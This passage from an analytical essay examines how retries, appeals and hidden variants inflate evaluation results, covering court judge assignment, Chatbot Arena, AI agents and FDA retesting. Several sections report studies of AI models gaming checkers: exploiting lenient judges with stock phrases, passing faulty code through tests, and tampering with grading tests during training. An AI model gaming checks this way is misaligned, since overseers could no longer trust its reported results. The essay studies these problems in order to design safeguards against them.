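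The rules often rely on the plaintiff to disclose the connection on a form. The plaintiffs in *Dongguan Deego* and *Crimpit* did not. A clerk who sees only the new complaint may have no reason to look for an old one. A local rule is also less effective when the plaintiff refiles in another district, as Dongguan Deego did. Tharp got that case back only because the sellers appeared and a judge in Pennsylvania agreed to transfer it.

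Related-case rules can also help plaintiffs get a judge they prefer. In Alabama, the team that later gave up had marked its lawsuit as related to a closed case before Judge Myron Thompson, who had ruled in favour of transgender plaintiffs in a dispute over driver's licences. If the court had accepted that link, the team would have got the judge it wanted without refiling.

In Waco, the 2022 order did not apply to patent cases related to earlier ones. RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright’s Caseload in 2024* explains that Albright therefore continued to receive cases beyond the random share. The 11% figure excludes these related cases. A patent owner who had once drawn Albright could sue another company over the same patent and expect to get him again, just as an agent that finds the +2 evaluator can return to that evaluator with its next item.

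The same rule thus stops a plaintiff from retrying after an unwelcome draw and preserves the benefit of a welcome one. For a single dispute, this is still an improvement, because the plaintiff has to live with the first draw either way. Across many lawsuits, the rule is safe only if the plaintiff can't decide after the draw which cases count as related. Otherwise, the plaintiff can declare the connection only when it likes the judge, which restores the choice that the draw was supposed to remove.

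## Evidence from AI leaderboards and automated checking

A company that tests ten versions of an AI model in private and publishes the best score may leave no public trace of the other nine, whereas a plaintiff who dismisses a lawsuit and files it again leaves two entries in the court records. Extra draws in AI evaluation can also take little effort, since a program can often rerun an automated check within seconds.

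### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a score

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers or declare a tie. The models are the items and the visitors are the evaluators. A company with a model on the site doesn't choose who votes on it, and a visitor's general leniency cancels out because it applies to both answers.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength *βᵢ* and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability

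*1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))*

Arena finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. On the conventional Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead wins 52%. Two models that never meet can still be compared if a chain of shared opponents links them.

This calculation assumes that the votes for each model are a representative sample. Even if that is true for every variant a company tests, it may not be true for the one the company publishes, because the company picked that variant for its high score.

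### The private variants

To find out how often companies did this, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. According to the abstract of the conference version, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

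The attributions are based on how the models identified themselves. One model identified itself as Meta's in 73 answers, but a few attributions rest on a single answer. Self-reports can also be wrong. Some systems that pass each prompt on to another model identified themselves as ChatGPT, though the researchers attributed them to Arena itself. The exact count is therefore uncertain, but such errors are unlikely to explain most of the 27.

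The audit couldn't show how much Meta gained, because the scores of the unpublished variants remained private. Singh and colleagues instead simulated the process, drawing the scores of up to 50 variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200. The best of ten variants scored about 100 points above the mean, which implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. With a standard deviation of 27 points, even the best of 20 variants would score only about 50 points above the mean.

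In the live test described earlier, four other models ranked between the two identical copies. The researchers also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. If their margins of error were about 20 points, like those of the identical copies, chance alone would rarely produce a 38-point gap, so some of the gap probably reflects a real difference.

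Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this and said that Cohere had tested no private variants before their experiment.

### How much of the gain is luck

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the effect was much smaller. It estimated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points.

A rough calculation supports an estimate of that size. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points of score. The best of 50 identical models would score 2.25 standard errors above average, or about 14 points. With 27 identical models and 1,000 votes each, the minimum in Arena's policy, the best would score about 22 points above average.

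The simulation produced a much larger gain because it measured real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues describe the simulated scores as the variants' true scores, so the winning variant really would be 100 points better than average. The company would be choosing among items, and its published score would be accurate. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers object that the simulation mixes real differences with noise in the scores, but that doesn't match Singh and colleagues' description.

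Private testing would still give that company an advantage over a rival that must choose its model without seeing Arena scores. Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one this way. Whether the advantage is unfair depends on who can use it. Arena says that any company may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was available.

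Arena also argues that fresh votes soon remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. But if the earlier votes still count, fresh votes only dilute that part. A model that gained 11 points from 3,000 selected votes would still have a 6.6-point advantage after 2,000 fresh votes, and it would need 30,000 to bring this down to 1 point. A score based only on the fresh votes would not have this bias from the start.

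New votes can't correct an error that most visitors share. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test designed to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. But if visitors generally prefer a certain style to a correct answer, a company can use what it learns from private tests to exploit that preference.

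The score may also belong to a different model from the one people can use. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the organisers' statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organisers said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the public version to the site. More votes on the customised model would have made its score more precise but revealed little about the public version.

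### What Arena changed

The organisers first responded to the audit by saying that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company could still choose which model to release by looking at the scores.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated 30 April 2026, still allows this choice. A company may test several anonymous variants, see their results privately and withdraw any of them. Once Arena begins testing a publicly available model, however, the company can't stop the test or keep the score from appearing. A company that wants a score on the day it announces a model must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, keeps these rules.

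The main change is that Arena now labels an anonymously tested model's score "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release. Arena had first promised this label only for models whose makers tested more than ten variants at once, and had required 2,000 new votes to remove it. The new rule covers every anonymously tested model but sets no specific number of votes.

Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time. The policy doesn't require companies to publish the number of variants they tested or the scores of those they dropped. Readers can tell that selection may have occurred, but they can't correct for it without knowing the number of variants.

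### How many hidden tries a lead could survive

Yang and Chen ask how many hidden tries a published lead could survive, so they don't need to know how many there were. They measure, in standard errors, the lead of a company's published model over a rival from another company. If the company tested only one model, and that model is no better than the rival, the lead has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.64 standard errors.

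Now suppose the company tested *k* variants, all exactly as good as the rival, and published the best. This is the worst case in which no variant is truly better. Let *r* be the correlation between the variants' leads. The chance that the published lead exceeds *z* standard errors is

*1 − E[Φ((z − √r · z₀)/√(1 − r))ᵏ]*

Here *z*₀ is the part of the lead common to all the variants, as in the earlier formula for correlated draws, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. Given *z*₀, the leads are independent, so the *k*th power is the probability that every lead is below *z*. *E* averages this probability over *z*₀. The leads are correlated even when the variants' own scores are not, because the company compares all the variants with the same rival.

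In the scenarios where 27 tries count as 5 to 19 independent ones, the lead must exceed about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.64. A company whose variants closely resemble one another needs a lead at the lower end of that range.

Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six fixed tests. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to support the claim even if the model had been tried only once, and the median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Those rankings may still be right, but the tests couldn't establish which of the two models was better. For most neighbours on this leaderboard, hidden selection is a minor concern compared with ordinary sampling error.

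The top-ranked model was one of the three exceptions, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors. A correlation of at least 0.56 between every pair of hidden variants would be enough for its claim to first place to survive 13 tries, but not 20. Surviving 27 would require a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. The claim for third place, with a lead of 1.81 standard errors, would fail with only three tries. On a later version of the leaderboard, a claim with a lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction at 27 tries.

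These searches are hypothetical. The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and Yang and Chen don't claim that companies on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested variants in secret. The method also requires a company to choose all its variants before it sees any results. The calculation doesn't cover a company that uses each score to design the next variant, which can keep improving its fit to the test.

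### Inflation without hidden variants

The optimizer's curse inflates the top score on a leaderboard even if nobody hides anything. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation for 14 AI benchmarks. The method repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, ranks the models again, and measures how far the winner's score on the smaller set exceeds the same model's score on all the tasks. It then scales the difference down to allow for the benchmark's larger size.

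The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered that score to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

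To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction works because every model in the ranking is visible. Private variants would add inflation that no one can detect from the published scores, so that inflation needs a separate correction.

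### New work and repeated checks

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often work until the result passes an automated check. The check might be software tests, a comparison with a known answer, or another model acting as judge. An agent's own decision that it has finished is a poor substitute for such a check. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

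After a rejection, the agent can redo the task and submit new work, which may be better, or rerun the check on the same work, which can change only the verdict.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate what happens when an agent makes a new, independent attempt after every rejection and stops at the first acceptance. The accepted attempt is wrong with probability

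*b/s*

In this formula, *s* is the probability that the check accepts an attempt, and *b* (which is not leniency here) is the probability that an attempt is both wrong and accepted. The agent needs 1/*s* attempts on average.

Suppose half of all attempts are wrong, and the check misjudges 10% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Then *b* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.5, so 10% of accepted work is wrong. This share is the same whether the check accepts the first attempt or the twentieth, because the earlier rejections were of different work. But if an unchanged item fails twice and then passes, the two failures are strong evidence that it is wrong.

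Retrying with new work is riskier when the task is too hard for the agent. If 95% of attempts are wrong, a single attempt has a 9.5% chance of being both wrong and accepted. An agent that retries until its work is accepted needs about seven attempts on average, and the accepted work is wrong 68% of the time. A limit on attempts would leave many of these tasks unfinished instead of wrongly marked as done.

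Repeated checks can make the result more or less reliable, depending on how the agent uses them. The figures below hold if the checker's errors are independent from one check to the next and the agent starts again with new work after a final rejection.

| Rule for accepting an attempt | Accepted work that is wrong, if half of attempts are wrong | Accepted work that is wrong, if 95% of attempts are wrong |
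|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 68% |
| Two checks, and both must accept | 1.2% | 19% |
| Up to five checks, and one acceptance is enough | 29% | 89% |

Small error rates add up in long tasks. In a 16-step task where half of the attempts at each step are wrong, an agent that uses one check per step makes at least one error 81% of the time. Requiring two acceptances at each step lowers this to 18%.

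Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems, in which later problems depended on earlier answers. The model solved all 70 chains when it worked step by step with an accept-or-reject check, and 65 when it answered each chain in one go. The two methods differed in more than the check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the check's effect. In a separate arithmetic task, the model's error rate varied sharply from step to step, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

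### When the checker's errors are not random

The formula also assumes that the check is equally likely to accept any wrong attempt. Real checkers have particular weaknesses, and an agent may find them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, an attacker looked for faulty code that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

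If every task had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, a second attempt alone would have raised the success rate to 33%. The smaller increase suggests that some tests are easy to fool and others resist repeated attacks. A stable test also returns the same result for the same code each time, so an agent gains nothing by rerunning the test and has to change the code.

Rerunning a check helps an agent pass when the result varies between runs, as with an AI judge or a test that depends on timing. If the record keeps only the latest verdict, the agent can rerun the check until chance turns a fail into a pass, and a reader can't distinguish that pass from one obtained on the first run.

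Jarmak describes a kind of record that would expose this. It links each verdict to the exact version of the work that received it, the version of the checker, and the environment in which the checker ran. Corrected work gets a new identity. If the system also logs every run, a second check of the same version appears as a second verdict and can't be mistaken for a verdict on new work.

### How much AI judges disagree

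An agent that can switch judges gains more when the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine AI judges on about 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their verdicts is only as precise as the average of

*n/(1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent verdicts. For the nine judges this is about 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

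A panel can be a poor safeguard when its verdicts are averaged and still offer plenty of choice to an agent that keeps only the highest. The average of the nine judges' verdicts is only as precise as an average of 2.2 independent draws, but their correlation of 0.39 multiplies the gain from picking the best of nine by √(1 − 0.39), or 0.78, which gives 1.16 standard deviations. That equals the gain from five independent draws. For the ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, the gain equals that from about seven. These figures treat verdicts as normally distributed, so they are only approximate for judges that are simply right or wrong.

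All nine judges were right on 29% of items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1%. On the remaining 66%, whether the verdict was right depended on which judge gave it. An agent couldn't exploit all of these disagreements, because a judge's mistake may go against the agent.

Judges also differ in how easily they can be fooled. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers submitted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. One judge, Llama-3-70B, accepted 80.6% of them on average, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. An agent trying to get such answers accepted would choose Llama-3-70B over o1 if it could.

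Even a checker with fixed rules can be lenient or strict, depending on its settings. In another study from the review, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. Here the lenient setting was more accurate, so an agent that looked for it would have got a more accurate verdict.

### Whether agents do this unprompted

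These measurements show what an agent could gain by asking again, but not how often agents do so on their own. People at AI companies chose which Arena variants to publish, Zhao and colleagues set the rules for retrying, and the two studies of correlated errors measured judges without letting an agent choose among them.

There is better evidence that models learn to exploit a checker's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which an AI judge accepted certain stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs came to consist of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, two of eight models learned during training to interfere with the tests that graded them. Both cases show that training can reward a model for getting undeserved approval. But the first model changed its answer and the other two tampered with the grader, which is different from resubmitting the same work in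 the hope of a better verdict.

Gupta and Joshi also report that no studies have yet examined how errors in checking long, multi-step work affect the agents trained on it. To test resampling directly, researchers could give agents a check with random errors, let them rerun it without limit, and log every run. An agent trying to get an accurate verdict would have reason to rerun the check after any surprising result, pass or fail, whereas an agent trying only to pass would rerun it only after fails.

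## Which retries leave the guarantee intact

Banning retries would stop an agent from collecting verdicts until it gets one it likes, but it would also make every mistake final. In the earlier example, one appeal cut the share of good items that wrongly failed from 10% to 1%. Some evaluations also never finish, because an automated check crashes or an examiner falls ill. Some retries are therefore worth allowing, provided the agent can't gain by choosing when they happen.

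Drug manufacturers face this problem whenever a batch fails a laboratory test, because the fault may be in the drug or the test. The US drug regulator, the FDA, lets firms retest but objects to "testing into compliance", in which a firm repeats a test until the batch passes and then ignores the failures (*Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, 2022).

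### Two draws, counted three ways

Suppose each verdict is favourable with probability 1/2, regardless of earlier verdicts. The agent stops at the first favourable verdict or after two verdicts, whichever comes first. A favourable verdict counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0.

| Verdicts | Probability | Best verdict | Average verdict | Number of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
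| Unfavourable, then favourable | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Unfavourable twice | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected value | | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

An agent that reports its best verdict scores 0.75 on average instead of 0.5. Making it report the average of all its verdicts removes only half of that gain, because the agent still stops at a favourable first verdict, with an average of 1, and asks for a second only when the first is unfavourable and another may raise the average.

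Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for this bias. It equals the covariance between the average and the number of verdicts, with the sign reversed, divided by the expected number of verdicts. Here the covariance is −0.1875, because high averages tend to come from short records, and 0.1875/1.5 = 0.125. If the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, the expected average is

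*p ln(1/p)/(1 − p)*

where *p* is the chance of a favourable verdict. This is 0.69 when *p* is 1/2. For a bad item with a 10% chance of passing, it is 0.26, more than two and a half times the true figure.

Recording every attempt is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) describes the same effect in clinical trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work. Such trials can greatly overestimate the benefit, especially when they are small, even if they report all their data. Trials that continue to the end tend to underestimate it, and a small upward bias remains across all trials combined.

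Wald's identity gives a way to remove the bias. If *N* is the number of verdicts and *μ* is the expected value of each, then

*E[total of the verdicts] = μ × E[N]*

The identity requires *E[N]* to be finite and the agent to decide whether to make each draw without knowing its result. In the example, the agent always asks for a first verdict, which adds 1/2 to the expected total. Half the time it asks for a second verdict, which adds 1/2 × 1/2. The expected total is 0.75, and dividing it by the expected number of verdicts, 1.5, gives 0.5.

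An institution can apply this to a large group of similar items by dividing the favourable verdicts by all the verdicts. A thousand items would produce about 750 favourable verdicts out of 1,500. The method doesn't work for one item, whose ratio is the biased average in the table. It also gives the wrong answer if the items differ, because weak items get more verdicts. If half the items have a 90% chance of a favourable verdict and half have a 10% chance, the pooled ratio is about 39%, although the average chance is 50%. Counting only first verdicts avoids both problems.

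Records of evaluators can be biased in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent returns to an evaluator once after a favourable verdict and never after an unfavourable one. An evaluator who is favourable half the time will have an expected favourable rate of 0.375 in the agent's records, because the agent never seeks a second verdict that might offset an unfavourable first one. Shin and colleagues prove that drawing more often from sources that have done well biases their averages downward. An institution that used these records to find lenient evaluators would underestimate their leniency.

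### Retries with causes unrelated to the verdict

Suppose a checking program crashes one time in ten, before it reaches a verdict and for reasons unrelated to the item. The agent can rerun it until it finishes, and the chance of a favourable verdict is still 1/2, because a crash is as likely to stop a run that would have ended favourably as one that would have ended unfavourably.

Replacing a missing verdict can bias the results when its absence depends on what it would have been. Suppose half the reviewers like a paper, and half of those who dislike it never reply because they are too polite to say so. An editor who replaces every silent reviewer will get favourable reviews two-thirds of the time. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (2023) uses the statisticians' terms for these cases. The verdicts lost in the crashes are "missing completely at random", and the polite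 reviewers' verdicts are "missing not at random".

The safest time to identify a fault is before the result is known. FDA tells analysts who spill a solution to record the accident immediately, and not to finish a test they know will be invalid just to see the result. Once a batch has failed, a retest may replace the original result only if the laboratory clearly identifies an error, and even then the firm must keep the original data. If the laboratory finds no error, the failed result counts alongside the retests.

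Retrying because of a real error can still introduce bias if people look for errors only after a failure. Suppose 10% of hearings contain a fault that is unrelated to the verdict, and an investigation always finds it. In the example, investigating only the unfavourable verdicts and rehearing the faulty cases once raises the chance of a favourable outcome from 50% to 52.5%. Investigating a random sample of all verdicts instead would leave it at 50%.

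The agent shouldn't decide what counts as a fault, because it has a reason to call every unwelcome verdict a malfunction. In Jarmak's design for coding agents, the controlling system must first decide whether a failure came from the work, the environment or the evaluator. A network outage is a reason to rerun the check, but it isn't evidence that the code is wrong.

### A number of draws set in advance

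An agent that always gets two verdicts and must average them has an expected score of 0.5. If the verdicts are independent, their average has half the variance of a single verdict. The number of verdicts must be exact, because a maximum, such as the limit of two in the two-draw example, still lets the agent stop when it is ahead.

The method for combining verdicts must also be chosen in advance. With two verdicts on every item, the expected result is 0.5 if the verdicts are averaged, 0.75 if the better one counts and 0.25 if the worse one counts. An agent that could choose the method afterwards would choose the better verdict. Jarmak recommends writing down the rule for approving a new version of an agent before running the first comparison.

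The FDA recommends that firms set the maximum number of retests beforehand and not adjust it to the results. It also warns against averaging a failed result with its retests. If a drug must contain 90–110% of the stated dose, results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which would pass. So would 80, 85 and 105, although these vary so much that the test may be unreliable. Another objection, which follows from the two-draw example, is that a batch that passes at 91 never gets the further tests that might have lowered its average.

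### Rehearing favourable verdicts too

The bias in appeals disappears if favourable and unfavourable verdicts are equally likely to get a second hearing. Let *u* be the share of unfavourable verdicts that go to a second hearing and *f* the share of favourable ones. If the new verdict replaces the old, the chance of a favourable outcome is

*p + (u − f)p(1 − p)*

With *p* = 1/2, an agent that appeals every loss and no wins has a 0.75 probability of winning. If its opponent also appeals every loss, the probability returns to 0.5. Giving both sides a right of appeal doesn't preserve the guarantee if only one side uses it. Even when both sides appeal, unequal rates can favour one of them: if the agent appeals 60% of its losses and the opponent appeals 20% of theirs, the agent wins 60% of the time.

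Letting both sides appeal also removes the advantage an agent can gain from differences in leniency. In the standard pool of five evaluators, an agent that appeals after drawing an evaluator with leniency −2 or −1 gains 0.75 on average. If an opponent also appeals after a draw of +1 or +2, and each appeal goes to one of the other four evaluators, the expected leniency returns to 0.

A second evaluator who errs as often as the first doesn't make the outcome more accurate. If evaluators misjudge 10% of items and the new verdict always replaces the old, 10% of final verdicts are wrong. A second hearing reduces errors only if it is more careful than the first or if its verdict is combined with the first instead of replacing it. For example, every item could get two hearings, with a third to settle disagreements. If errors are independent, this rule reduces wrong verdicts to 2.8% and requires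 an average of 2.18 hearings per item. It treats favourable and unfavourable first verdicts alike, so the agent can't choose to retry only the unfavourable ones.

An agent asking people about their preferences usually has no opponent to appeal the answers it likes. When the mother says "banker", nobody arguing for medicine insists that the child also ask the father. An institution can make up for this by sending some favourable answers to a second evaluator, but it must keep the retry rates for favourable and unfavourable answers equal whatever the agent does. The simplest way is to select the answers for retry at random instead of letting the agent choose them.

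### A reader who sees every answer

A reader who reasons by Bayes' rule can accept an agent's choice of when to stop. Suppose half of all items are good, evaluators independently pass 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, and the agent stops after a pass or two tries. A reader who sees the whole record should reach these conclusions:

| Record | How often it occurs | Probability that the item is good |
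|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50% | 90% |
| Fail, then pass | 9% | 50% |
| Fail twice | 41% | 1.2% |

The reader's belief, weighted by how often each record occurs, averages 50%, which is where it started. The agent can get more passes by retrying, but on average this doesn't make the reader more confident.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof that the stopping rule doesn't matter to such a reader. Bayes' rule compares the probability of the record if the item is good with its probability if the item is bad. Given the verdicts, a rule that depends only on them would stop at the same point in either case, so it contributes the same factor to both probabilities, and that factor cancels. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter who reports all the data can't fool anyone by keeping the stopping rule secret.

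The argument fails when earlier verdicts are hidden. A reader who sees only the final pass and assumes it was the first try will think the item is 90% likely to be good, when the true probability is 84%.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* discusses a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both biases equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. If the speaker chose those three positions before the flips, the coin is 89% likely to favour heads. But if the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6%. The same true statement supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

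The decision to ask again can also be informative if it reflects something outside the record. An author who privately knows that a paper is weak might give up after one rejection, while a confident author tries again, so a reader would have to count persistence as evidence of quality. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) draws this distinction for a system that chooses which questions to ask. The system's choice of question adds no evidence if it depends only on what the system has already observed, but a refusal to answer may. If evaluators decline to judge 5% of good items and 30% of bad ones, a refusal lowers the chance that an item is good from 50% to 14%.

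The reader must also know how each evaluator tends to answer. Suppose an item fails with a 90%-accurate evaluator and then passes with a lenient one who passes 99% of good items and half of bad ones. The item has an 18% chance of being good, but a reader who thinks the evaluators are alike will estimate 50%.

These rates can change with the subject. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 question answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Acceptance was good evidence that an answer was correct on GPQA Diamond but no evidence of it on Humanity's Last Exam, where the small difference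 could be due to chance.

Finally, the reader needs a sensible prior. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated a simulation that Jeffrey Rouder had used to defend flexible stopping. Rouder's simulated researchers collected data until the odds between two hypotheses reached 10 to 1 or they had 25 observations. The odds they calculated matched how often each hypothesis was true, because the simulation drew its true values from the same prior that the researchers used. With priors chosen for convenience, as is usual in practice, the odds could fail to match. A reader with an unrealistic prior can be right on average over hypothetical cases drawn from that prior and still be misled about the items that an agent actually submits.

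### Tests that hold at any stopping time

Some institutions want a limit on wrong passes that doesn't depend on a prior. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains one method as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the item is bad, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Large winnings are evidence that the item is good.

With the usual 90%-accurate evaluators, each pass can multiply the gambler's money by 9 and each fail divide it by 9. If the item is bad, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning one unit into 20. Otherwise, a plan to stop at 20 would be worth more than one unit on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. In general, if *M* is the gambler's money,

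*P(M ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ*

This is Ville's inequality, and the agent can't beat this bound by choosing when to stop. If an institution accepts an item once its passes outnumber its fails by two, when the gambler has 81 units, a bad item has at most a 1 in 81 chance of being accepted, even if the agent may retry forever.

According to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a test designed for a known schedule of checks can be better at detecting a real effect than a test with this protection, given the same data. An institution that can enforce a fixed number of draws may therefore prefer to do so. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that ordinary fixed-sample tests lose their guarantees when people can stop in response to the data.

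Zhang, Foster and Sedoc apply this method to a person who questions a language model before accepting its claim. In their main example, the model says a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule breaks at least one of *J* requirements, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing this, however persuasive the model is.

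Let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

*q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)*

Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1/*q̄*, and a single failed check ends the review. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. Suppose a correctly performed check exposes a false claim half the time. With δ = 5%, the evidence must reach 20, so five passes are enough for a person who makes no mistakes, because 2⁵ = 32. If the person performs only 90% of checks correctly, six are needed. For a list of 100 requirements and the same 90% reliability, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks.

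The guarantee covers one review of one unchanged claim. A revised answer starts a new review, and the theorem sets no limit on errors across repeated reviews. If each review wrongly accepts a false claim with probability *d*, and the model submits *n* false answers, the chance that at least one is accepted is at most *nd*. When the reviews are independent and *nd* is small, the chance is close to *nd*. For ten independent reviews, it is 9.6% when *d* is 1% and 40% when *d* is 5%.

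One remedy is to make each review stricter than the last. The institution could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first review, 1.25% in the second, and halve the allowance in each later one. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, even with unlimited restarts. If each pass doubles the evidence, the first review requires six passes, the second seven and the third eight. This works only if the institution can recognise restarts, so that an agent can't present its third attempt as its first.

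Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude questions about preferences from their guarantees because their method needs a claim that is true or false independently of the review. A claim about a child's goal may not meet that condition. If the rule is that whatever a parent answers becomes the goal, "banker" isn't a false answer that more checks could expose, and only a rule about whose answer counts can protect that case.

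### What each measure blocks, and its cost

Most institutions can't run a formal test on every verdict, but they can make particular moves harder.

| Measure | Moves it blocks or weakens | What the agent can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the first draw binding | Retries and appeals; discarding too, if the verdict goes straight to the reader | Time its submission | Errors become final |
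| Return the item to its first evaluator | Retries and appeals aimed at a more lenient evaluator | Exploit noise | One evaluator's bias persists |
| Hide the rota until submission | Timing | Retry, appeal or discard | Conflicts of interest come to light late |
| Charge for retries | Retries and appeals with little chance of success | Pay, if a pass is valuable enough | People with little money lose valid second hearings |
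| Publish all attempts | Discarding, and retries that rely on secrecy | Time its submission | Readers have to interpret the record |

A binding first draw is the strongest protection against retries, but it again makes wrong verdicts final. An exception for crashes and other faults unrelated to the verdict reduces that problem without giving the agent a choice.

Returning an item to its first evaluator, as related-case rules do in court, is useful when the agent can keep the better verdict, because the agent can then exploit only noise. A different evaluator is better when every verdict counts. With a leniency variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1, the average of two verdicts has a variance of 2.5 if one randomly drawn evaluator gives both, and 1.25 if two different evaluators from the standard pool give one each. FDA accordingly says that it is often important for a second analyst to carry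 out retests. A second analyst is suitable here because FDA also advises firms to report every result.

Hiding the rota barely slows the process, but it prevents people from objecting to an unsuitable evaluator before they submit. If they are allowed to object afterwards, someone else has to judge their reasons. An agent facing the standard pool that could reject one evaluator without giving a reason would reject a −2 or a −1 and gain 0.75 points on average, as much as from a one-sided appeal.

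A fee works best if agents know the quality of their own items. A good item that has wrongly failed has a 90% chance of passing next time, and a bad one has a 10% chance. A fee between 10% and 90% of the value of a pass therefore deters retries of bad items but not of good ones. Refunding the fee after a pass widens this range to between one-ninth and nine times that value, and means that agents with good items seldom pay. Neither version deters an agent to whom a pass is worth far more than the institution assumed, and even a refundable fee excludes agents who can't raise the money.

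Publishing all attempts lets the agent keep retrying but gives readers the number of attempts, which they need. Leaderboards with private testing have withheld this number. The next evaluator, however, should not see the record of earlier attempts. An evaluator who knows that two colleagues have failed an essay may fail it out of deference, and a reader who treats the three verdicts as independent will then give the first two too much weight. Conferences that pass old reviews to new reviewers accept this risk to reduce repeated work.
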